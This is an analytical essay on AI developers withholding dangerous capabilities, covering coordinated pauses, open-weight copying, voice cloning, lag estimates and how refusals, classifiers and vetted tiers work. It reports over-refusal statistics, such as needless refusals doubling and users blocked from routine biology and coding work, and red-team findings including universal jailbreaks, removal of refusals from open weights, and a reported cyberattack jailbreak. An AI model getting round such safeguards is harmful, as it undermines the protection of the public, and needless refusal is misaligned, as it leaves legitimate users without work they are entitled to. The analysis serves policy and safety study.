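Breaking ranks brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. So with these payoffs, two developers can keep holding back out of self-interest alone if each cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one.

But a developer may think that one release will decide the race. If it expects the first company with AI that can improve itself to gain a permanent lead, the next round hardly matters to it, and δ falls towards zero. Cooperation is then weakest for the most dangerous capabilities.

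Developers can also build a history of cooperation on smaller matters. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety tests, reports of near misses, and shared computing power for safety research. He expects such projects to make each company more invested in the others' good behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. This seems a sensible start, though a company gives up much less by sharing a test than by postponing a product.

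**Visible pauses.** A developer can only respond to a broken promise if it finds out about it. Suppose a breach stays hidden for k rounds, so that the cheat gets 5 each time before the other side reacts. Holding back is then worthwhile only if

δᵏ ≥ 0.5

If the breach is discovered after one round, δ has to be at least 0.5, as before. If it is discovered after three rounds, δ has to be at least about 0.79, so both developers have to be much more patient for the arrangement to survive.

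Anyone could walk into a store to check whether Dick's had stopped selling rifles, but it is much harder to check that a company has stopped training a model. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme meant to address this. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and other developers are told and pause work on similar models. They investigate the danger and put safeguards in place, and nobody resumes until a model meets agreed safety thresholds.

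The warning could come from the developer or from an auditor that tests every company's models. To catch cheats, the companies could protect whistleblowers, or let an outside body read documents and interview staff. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that without such measures the scheme relies on goodwill. They also leave open how dangerous a model has to be to fail and which models count as similar, so a company that wanted to continue could insist that its own model was different.

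Competition law complicates any joint pause, since an American court might treat an agreement between rivals to stop releasing products as an illegal restriction of output.

**Rivals that share the fear.** The payoffs themselves may also be wrong. The table gives a developer 5 for releasing alone, which assumes that winning is good for the winner. A developer that thought the capability might cause a catastrophe, with itself among the victims, would value winning less. If releasing alone is worth only 2, the table becomes:

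| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A releases** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B holds back, and to release if B releases. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, but each still has to trust the other to keep it. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will.

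Anthropic's stated position fits this second table better. It says it expects to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same, but that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters in July that pacing development was "in everyone's interest". In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

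Statements like these are easy to make, however, and a company in a true prisoner's dilemma could make the same conditional offer, confident that its rivals would never accept it. Letting inspectors in before any rival has agreed would be more convincing, because it requires a sacrifice and makes it harder to cheat later.

Trust also gets harder as the number of developers grows. If five companies each have a 90% chance of holding back and decide independently, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Their decisions probably aren't fully independent, because each company is watching the others, and a visible pause by one could make the rest more likely to hold back. But American developers also worry about Chinese competitors, including some that publish their model weights, and one company outside the agreement may be enough to end the delay for everyone.

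## Copying, open weights and voice cloning

A rival that publishes its model weights undermines a developer's refusal to release a capability more completely than one that only sells a similar product. When Sportsman's Warehouse sought Walmart's ammunition customers, it had to order another box of cartridges for each sale. A prison that had found a willing pharmacy had to return to it for every dose. In both cases, someone had to make each additional unit and agree to supply it.

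A set of model weights only has to be made once, because anyone who has it can copy it. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit internet connection. The copy works as well as the original, and its new owner can pass it on just as easily. Among the older products, only seeds are nearly as easy to copy, because plants reproduce. The sterile seeds that Monsanto gave up would have prevented that.

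Copying also makes a recall almost hopeless. Suppose 1,000 people download a model, the developer asks them all to delete it, and each of them independently has a 99% chance of doing so. The chance that no copy survives is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000, and a single surviving copy is enough to supply everyone again.

A developer that publishes weights gives up the control that comes with hosted access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that this loss is permanent, and Pilz and colleagues call publication irreversible for the same reason.

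Unlike thiopental, model weights do not expire. A copied model falls behind as newer ones improve, but it keeps the capabilities it had when it was copied. If those were already enough to do harm, its age matters little.

### Leaks, distillation and independent work

A withheld capability can spread if someone steals or leaks the weights, a rival distils the model from its outputs, or another developer builds the same thing independently. All three have happened, and withholding affects each differently.

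The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023, with 7 to 65 billion weights each. Meta sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

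Meta's arrangement resembled tiered access, except that each approved researcher had the whole model and could give it to anyone. People without approval could get it about a week later. A customer with hosted access can pass on only the answers he gets, so a developer that keeps its weights on its own machines has to trust far fewer people, though thieves may still steal them.

Researchers at Stanford University showed in March 2023 how cheap distillation can be. They paid less than $500 to have one of OpenAI's hosted models write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and less than $100 more to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as OpenAI's did. It was only a partial copy, because 52,000 short examples could hardly have conveyed all of the larger model's knowledge. The Stanford team soon took its public demonstration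 offline, but it had already published the examples, so anyone could repeat the work.

The Chinese developer Z.ai is a good example of independent work. It has published weights since August 2022, when it released GLM-130B, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. That was three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so GLM-130B could not have been trained on ChatGPT's answers. It is much harder to tell how independent recent models are, because a developer can do its own research and also train on a rival's outputs.

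Not releasing a model stops outsiders from distilling it and makes theft less likely, but it does nothing to slow a rival's independent work.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. It did better than any earlier open-weight model but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. For example, if American developers restrict answers about attacks, a rival training on their models' answers would learn little about hacking. Nobody outside Moonshot knows whether that happened. If it did, restricting a use in a public model also slows its spread to open models.

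### Voice cloning

At least three large companies have withheld voice cloning, so it is a good test of whether restraint survives cheap copying.

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a model that could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. In June, Meta described Voicebox, which needed two seconds. Both companies published papers and sample audio but withheld the models because of the risk of misuse. Neither appears to have released the original model since.

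OpenAI had built its own cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022, according to its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The model needed 15 seconds of speech to clone a voice. In September 2023 OpenAI began using Voice Engine for ChatGPT's spoken replies, and in November for a service that reads text aloud, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. Both products offered only preset voices.

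Late that year OpenAI let a few partners use Voice Engine to clone real people's voices. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project.

OpenAI announced all this on 29 March 2024 and said that it would not release the model widely for the time being. Its partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create their own clones. OpenAI also wanted any wide release to include a check that the speaker had knowingly agreed and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people.

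By then a number of startups were already selling voice cloning, some of them to anybody (Fortune, 2024). ElevenLabs had opened its service to the public in January 2023. Fortune also reported that thousands of New Hampshire voters had received calls from a fake Joe Biden just before the state's presidential primary. OpenAI's restraint did not prevent those calls, since the callers had other tools to choose from.

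Withholding Voice Engine therefore delayed paying customers by a few months at most, from late 2022 to January 2023. Impersonators who wanted voice-cloning software that no company could switch off did not have to wait at all, because free software of this kind had been available to download since 2019. In spring 2022 a programmer, James Betker, also published the weights of Tortoise TTS, which imitates a voice from a few short clips.

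These substitutes may have been worse than Voice Engine. It is hard to tell, because only OpenAI's chosen partners could use its model to clone voices. But a fraudster does not need a perfect copy. A parent who hears what sounds like a frightened child on a bad phone line is unlikely to notice small flaws.

### Microsoft's attempt to withdraw a speech model

On 25 August 2025, two and a half years after withholding VALL-E, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, a speech model that anyone could download. It could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, and users could supply a recording of the voice they wanted.

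Eleven days later Microsoft removed the code. It had found people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to its project page, *VibeVoice* (2025). The company did not describe the misuse, but the page lists impersonation, fraud and disinformation as risks.

In an earlier version of the notice, which survives only in copies people made, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It could hardly have met that condition, because users already had the files.

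The model also remained available. Users backed it up within a day of the withdrawal and began writing their own fine-tuning code. In August 2026, a copy of the larger version's weights was still on Hugging Face with Microsoft's description. That description lists safeguards, including an inaudible watermark in the audio and a log of requests to detect abuse, but someone running a private copy has no reason to send Microsoft a log.

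Microsoft's withdrawal was only partial. Its project page still links to the weights of a smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters, though Microsoft has disabled the online demonstration. In December 2025 the company published an even smaller speech model with a set of ready-made voices. It seems to have decided that it could still publish speech models if it made cloning less convenient. That may deter casual users, but it does not affect people who kept copies of the original model.

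### Sellers' safeguards and what the restraint achieved

Companies that host voice cloning as a service can ask customers for evidence that the speaker consented. Microsoft sells voice cloning through its cloud business, Azure, under the name "personal voice". According to Microsoft's instructions, the customer has to upload a recording in which the speaker gives their name and agrees that a named company may use their voice.

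OpenAI now does something similar. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) announced broader access to OpenAI's Custom Voices, though still only for eligible customers. By October 2026, OpenAI required two recordings, one of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence and one for the model to imitate, and the voices had to match. An organisation could make at most 20 voices this way. Any customer could create a voice from a written description, but OpenAI told them not to request a real person's voice.

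A fraudster could try to fake the consent recording with another cloning tool, but anyone who can do that convincingly already has a tool good enough for the fraud. The check therefore mainly keeps OpenAI's own product from being used for fraud, much as Lundbeck's order forms kept its drug out of some prisons without stopping executions.

The evidence on how much fraud involves cloned voices is poor. Victims of phone fraud usually cannot tell whether the caller used AI, was a good mimic or happened to sound similar. The New Hampshire calls and the misuse of VibeVoice show that people abuse the technology, but not how often. It is therefore unclear whether the big companies' restraint reduced fraud.

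OpenAI's decision to withhold voice cloning might have helped in two ways. ChatGPT had an enormous audience, and a cloning button inside it would have reached many people who would never have looked for a specialist service. OpenAI also used its announcement to urge banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. If some banks listened, the warning was useful even though the capability was already on sale elsewhere.

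The delay was longest for people who wanted OpenAI's version for legitimate purposes, such as a hospital that was not among the chosen partners and had to wait or use a startup's product. Impersonators had less reason to care which company's model they used.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Voice cloning needs fairly small models, which are easier to reproduce than larger general-purpose ones. A developer that withholds a larger model therefore needs to know how soon an open-weight model is likely to match it.

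Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025, the best open-weight model was on average about three months behind the best closed one and about 7 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. When it repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, the average lag was four months and the gap was 8 points.

Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day in the period. It takes the open-weight model with the highest score by that day and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Test scores are noisy, so Epoch AI resamples them many times and recalculates the index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these samples.

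This rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still count as a match. If the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, the lag in 2026 rises from four months to six. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. It beat GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, but not Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from 18 November 2025, so by this stricter standard it was at least five months behind.

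AISI measured hacking ability separately in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that usually require an expert with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as two closed models from February, a lag of four months.

AISI also ran each model ten times on simulated networks. One test was the 32-step attack it had also used to test Mythos Preview. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from the previous November, which put it nearly seven months behind. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, none of which had active defenders.

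In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months, so it had since shrunk, at least up to the frontier of February 2026. AISI warned that the shorter lag did not indicate how soon open-weight models would match the large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Later measurements disagree on whether the gap is still closing. In September 2026, Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reported a longer lag for hacking, using Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

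| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
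| Raschka | General capability | December 2026 | 93 days for the closer of two models |

Mozilla also estimated that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, the lag would fall by 1.6 months with each doubling, and open-weight models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. Two fitted lines are weak evidence for that forecast, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. Barry's longer lag for hacking is also evidence against it.

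The choice of test can affect the measured lag more than the trend does. In August 2026, Z.ai reported that its new GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 came behind both on another test, which required models to turn flaws into working attacks.

Developers can also tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be an artefact, since people who run private tests often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

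All these lags run from a closed model's release, but the delay gained by withholding a capability runs from when the developer could have supplied it. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, outsiders have had three more months to catch up than the measured lag shows. If the company never releases the model, followers also can't learn from its answers. Four months is therefore probably too short an estimate of the delay when a developer keeps a capability entirely to itself, unless another closed developer releases the same capability.

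### Meta's change of policy

The lag also depends on what the best-funded developers choose to publish. After the LLaMA leak, Meta made open weights its policy. It released the weights of Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023 and kept releasing weights through Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models were the best way forward for the company and the world. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

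On 8 April 2026, Meta released its new leading model, Muse Spark, through hosted access, without publishing the weights. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate of how this affected the gap between open-weight models and the frontier. Muse Spark scored 155.1, a score closed models had first passed about two months earlier, on 5 February. If Meta had published the weights, the best open-weight model would have been about two months behind the frontier. Instead, the best one that month was Kimi K2.6, which was at least five months behind by the same measure.

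The scores are uncertain by several points, so the true difference could be smaller. Still, Meta's decision probably kept a better model out of open circulation for some months. This is so whether Meta acted for safety, for money (it could charge for something it had previously given away) or for both.

The change applies only to new models. People who downloaded Llama 3.1 can keep using it, and other companies still publish weights. In 2023, Meta was by far the richest company regularly publishing leading language models. By 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek had released open-weight models strong enough to lead the field, so Meta's withdrawal mattered less than it would have in 2023.

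### Whether an open substitute makes withholding pointless

A critic could accept all this and still say that a few months hardly matter, because anyone who can't get the best closed model can download one that is nearly as good for free. That objection is strong for most purposes, but it wrongly assumes that the weights are a finished product.

Many people who have the weights of a large model cannot run it. Mozilla compared open-weight models on a 100-point index of general capability. The best model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points less than the best overall, and the best that fits on one chip scored about 23 points less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that models small enough for a consumer's computer match the frontier within a year. Someone who wants to work privately at home may therefore have to wait about three times as long as the headline figure.

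He could instead rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company. He wouldn't need his own hardware, but a company could once again see his requests and close his account. However, there are many such companies, and he would only need to find one that is careless.

Open-weight models also take more work to set up and maintain. Mozilla found that 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57% had adopted open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Companies that run their own models have to handle security, updates and legal compliance. Criminals can ignore most of that, so the extra work probably deters legitimate users more than dangerous ones.

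The open models are cheaper to run. One run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress, but an attacker can afford many more attempts with it.

Quality is the best argument for withholding, as long as the harmful task needs the very best model. Suppose a developer withholds a model that scores 8 points above the best open-weight one, and open-weight models gain 16 points a year, which is roughly the pace implied by Epoch AI's 8-point gap and six-month lag. If attackers need a model as good as the withheld one, they have to wait six months. If one 4 points worse will do, they wait three months, and if today's open-weight models are already good enough, withholding gains nothing:

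delay = (score the task needs − best open-weight score today) ÷ yearly gain

Voice fraud is close to the last case, and some hacking may be too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. It did this for six releases of the browser. The fixes revealed where the flaws were, so an attacker did not need a model that could find them unaided. Early access to Mythos Preview helped Mozilla repair flaws, but until users installed each repair, attackers with weaker models could work from it.

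Finding unknown flaws is harder, and the gap between open-weight and closed models still seems to matter there. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If Barry's six to seven months are counted back from August, when GLM-5.3 appeared, that model matched the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. On that reading, attackers still had no open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview in mid-October.

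Even Z.ai, which normally publishes its models' weights, thought a short delay worthwhile. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. By 16 October, Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so the partners' head start lasted about two months at most. At the rates in Commey's illustrative example, a two-month head start would give defenders roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing first.

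## Refusals inside a general model compared with not selling a product

Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3 from the public for at most two months, then published it. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on selling the public a powerful model while blocking its most dangerous uses.

A shop that stops selling rifles no longer supplies them to customers who might misuse them, but a developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests still sells a model with the capability. The developer relies on the model to refuse, and on other software and staff to catch the cases where it doesn't.

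OpenAI's tests show how much skill refusals can hide. In one, testers asked Astra for proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show an attacker could use a security flaw. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the public's safeguards and 92% with the looser safeguards that some vetted users get.

### How the safeguards work and fail

Refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer collects many example requests and rewards the model for declining the harmful ones and helping with the harmless ones. OpenAI takes its examples from both real and invented conversations. It also trains the model in simulated computer environments, because a model with access to tools can do damage by running a command as well as by answering a question.

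This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but does not guarantee that it will. Contractor and colleagues point out that engineers can systematically debug ordinary software, but it is hard to be certain how an AI model will respond to something its developer did not foresee. The model may answer a harmful request that looks unfamiliar, or refuse a harmless one that resembles the harmful examples.

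Reducing one of these errors often increases the other. On prompts about severe biological harm, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for not refusing harmless biology questions was lower, at 0.978 compared with 0.989. Read as percentages, unsafe answers fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. That looks like a good trade, but a jailbreak score alone would not have shown the increase in refusals, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model in the same family, may have done well on jailbreak tests partly because it refuses too much.

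A misuse classifier is a separate AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. In OpenAI's version, a fast classifier first picks out messages about biology, chemistry or hacking. A slower model then decides which threat category, if any, an answer belongs to, and blocks the most dangerous answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the numbers Astra computes internally as it produces an answer. If there are signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check has finished.

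Classifiers have a hard job because nearly all requests are harmless. Let b be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged requests that really are harmful is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Then only about 1% of the flagged requests are harmful. Now add a slower second check that clears 99% of the harmless requests that were flagged and blocks 95% of the harmful ones. Nearly half of the blocked requests are now harmful, which is far better for users, but the two stages together miss about 6% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the first stage alone. These numbers are invented, but any developer that adds a second check to reduce false alarms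 faces the same trade-off.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. One question about a software flaw means little, but someone who keeps trying to turn flaws into attacks may have bad intentions. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, apply stricter refusals, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. OpenAI calls this kind of enforcement "a coarse tool". A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, can look much like a criminal, and a careful criminal may stay below the threshold.

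Banning a customer is even less precise when the customer is a company with thousands of users, since the ban would punish all of them. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person instead.

Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records. Anthropic now keeps all business traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify harmless requests it is blocking. Customers with confidential data may reasonably dislike this.

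Under Daybreak, OpenAI's vetted-access programme, organisations apply for their teams and individuals verify their identity. Individuals must also turn on extra account security, or they get only the standard version. Such checks may reject a capable researcher who lacks an employer or the right documents, and may admit a dishonest employee of a respectable company. An honest user's account can also be stolen, and OpenAI lists both stolen accounts and misuse by approved users as threats.

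### A contract with a hospital and a refusal to a user

Lundbeck's contracts let hospitals buy pentobarbital but not resell it to prisons. Like these safeguards, they were meant to let a company sell a useful product while barring one use of it. But a drug maker and an AI developer have to make very different decisions.

Lundbeck could screen its customers by refusing to sell to prisons, since its hospital customers do not carry out executions. An AI developer often has to screen individual requests, because the same customer may ask for help with a tax form and later with a computer virus. The virus request may also be legitimate, for instance if the customer writes antivirus software, and a classifier cannot determine that from the wording alone.

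This is why identity checks matter so much for hacking and biology. They turn part of the problem back into the one Lundbeck faced, deciding whether a buyer was trustworthy. The AI Security Institute's report on safeguards suggests that developers may find it easier to defend against misuse of capabilities with few legitimate applications, because they can block more requests without hurting other users.

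Failures also spread differently. A hospital that secretly sold a box of pentobarbital to a prison would have supplied one box. If a user finds a way past an AI model's safeguards, he may be able to use it again for many other requests, and tell other people about it. He can also keep trying until something works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

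1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, someone who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance. Account monitoring therefore helps even if it never blocks an answer, because a ban limits the number of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, though. An attacker learns from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work, but may also be repeating an idea that will never work.

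The same reasoning favours using several safeguards together. If a model answers 5% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10% of harmful answers, 0.5% of the requests get through, as long as the two fail independently. If the requests that get past the model also tend to get past the classifier, more get through. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

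An AI developer has a great advantage over a drug maker because it can still change a hosted model after selling access. It can fix a weakness for every customer at once, while a drug maker that discovers a leak in its distribution can only stop future deliveries.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's two leading models of June 2026 are the clearest example of tiered access. Anyone could buy Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was limited to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the two shared the same underlying model, which Anthropic confirms. Both had the same price, so they differed in their safeguards and in who could pass the vetting.

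When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually handles it instead, and the user is told. The same happens with apparent attempts at distillation, because a rival could use it to copy the model's abilities and release them without safeguards.

Handing a request to another model instead of refusing it reduces the harm from classifier mistakes. A student with an innocent biology question still gets an answer from a good model, so Anthropic can make its classifiers strict. Anthropic says that fewer than 5% of sessions involve any handover, and that in the rest Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. But the handover rate varies widely between users. Anthropic chose to redirect most biology and chemistry requests, so a biologist may hardly ever get the better model for her main work, while a lawyer may never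 notice the restriction.

The arrangement keeps a capability out of reach only if the weaker model lacks it. Axios wrote that Opus 4.8 did not have the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, but Anthropic later cast doubt on this. Shortly after the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to provide information about carrying out a cyberattack. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic replied that Opus 4.8 and other companies' models could have found the same vulnerability and produced an exploit. Opus 4.8 may well be too weak for the hardest attacks and still strong enough for this one. If so, Fable 5's safeguards withheld only the hacking skills that Opus 4.8 lacked.

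A developer can remove different safeguards for different users, so the tiers do not have to be ranked from most to least restricted. Anthropic planned to give some life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards. A drug maker cannot do anything similar, because a vial of pentobarbital works equally well for anyone who has it.

Fable 5 also shows how quickly a developer can change what a model will do. Anthropic withdrew the model in June after a government export directive and brought it back on 1 July with extra safeguards against the problem Amazon had found. Within days, some users complained that it was blocking basic biology questions and restricting more of their coding work. Anthropic admitted that some routine coding tasks would now go to Opus 4.8 and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. It had changed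 the product for all its customers in under three weeks, but the extra safeguards made the product worse for some of them.

### Astra's public and vetted versions

OpenAI had a similar problem before Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates on the leading models. OpenAI responded by splitting Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red.

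The tiers give vetted users more help in two ways. Daybreak Blue allows more defensive work on OpenAI's general models, while Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes the first new model for this tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.6 Sol and designed to refuse less often. A specially trained model can suit the job better, but the developer has to protect another set of weights, and these refuse less even with every classifier off.

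The public version of Astra refuses advanced security tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's tests compare how many tasks the models completed with standard safeguards and with those of Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
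| Simulated attacks for testing defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced hacking. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the tier allows defensive work without allowing everything else. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version than ordinary customers do, which refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. One model therefore has at least three levels of refusal, and a user's level depends partly on OpenAI's assessment of that user.

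The low completion rates in the standard columns are reassuring about ordinary requests, but they are weak evidence of how determined attackers would fare. A company that sold no hacking tool would have a completion rate of zero, and it would not have to keep working to stop people from raising it.

### How well the safeguards resist attack

The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The Institute's experts posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful requests, for every system they tested. Under these attacks, the models gave forbidden information about as accurately as they would have without safeguards.

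However, the effort required had risen sharply. For one model, the experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse, and it worked 98% of the time. For another leading model, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, and their attack worked 89% of the time. The Institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. That figure is arithmetically correct, but it compares only two models on one of the best-defended subjects. On a single model, the experts needed five hours to defeat the safeguards on biological misuse and ten minutes for those on another kind of harmful request. They also found a roughly tenfold difference between two companies' recent models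 on the same subject.

Better models did not reliably come with better safeguards. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, meaning capability explained about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It concluded that the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them. That is encouraging for companies willing to spend the money, but a careless rival with an equally good model may offer the same capability with hardly any protection.

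Evidence from 2026 suggests further progress, though most of that evidence comes from the developers' own accounts of outside tests. Anthropic reports that a bug bounty programme for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside tester found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

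A universal jailbreak may still be possible even though the testers found none in 1,000 hours. If testers like these found one every 333 hours on average, at a constant rate, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be about 5% (e^(−1000/333)). The result is therefore good evidence that the average is longer than 333 hours, but weak evidence that it is longer than 1,000. A large criminal group could put in 1,000 hours of work, although the company might notice and stop it first.

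People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Anthropic disputed the Amazon researchers' claim, which came only days after the launch. Without a shared scale, companies can also differ widely on how serious a lapse is. Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, according to Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*.

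OpenAI gave four private testing organisations more information about Astra's safeguards than ordinary customers have. According to OpenAI, none found a jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it says it has added protections against them. One part of this search used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and Anthropic also doubts it can prevent them completely.

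SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both kinds of error in Astra's safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it missed about half as many. But it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Astra's miss rate was 17% in SecureBio's test but 0.2% in OpenAI's test of severe biological harm. The tests contain different requests, and SecureBio may want models to refuse things that OpenAI deliberately allows. SecureBio has also noted that some of the answers a model gives can be much more dangerous than others. A developer's claim to block nearly all harmful requests therefore depends heavily on who decides what is harmful.

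### Refusals in published weights

Most of these protections disappear when a developer publishes the weights, because users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers. The AI Security Institute's experts needed about 20 minutes to defeat the safeguards of an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

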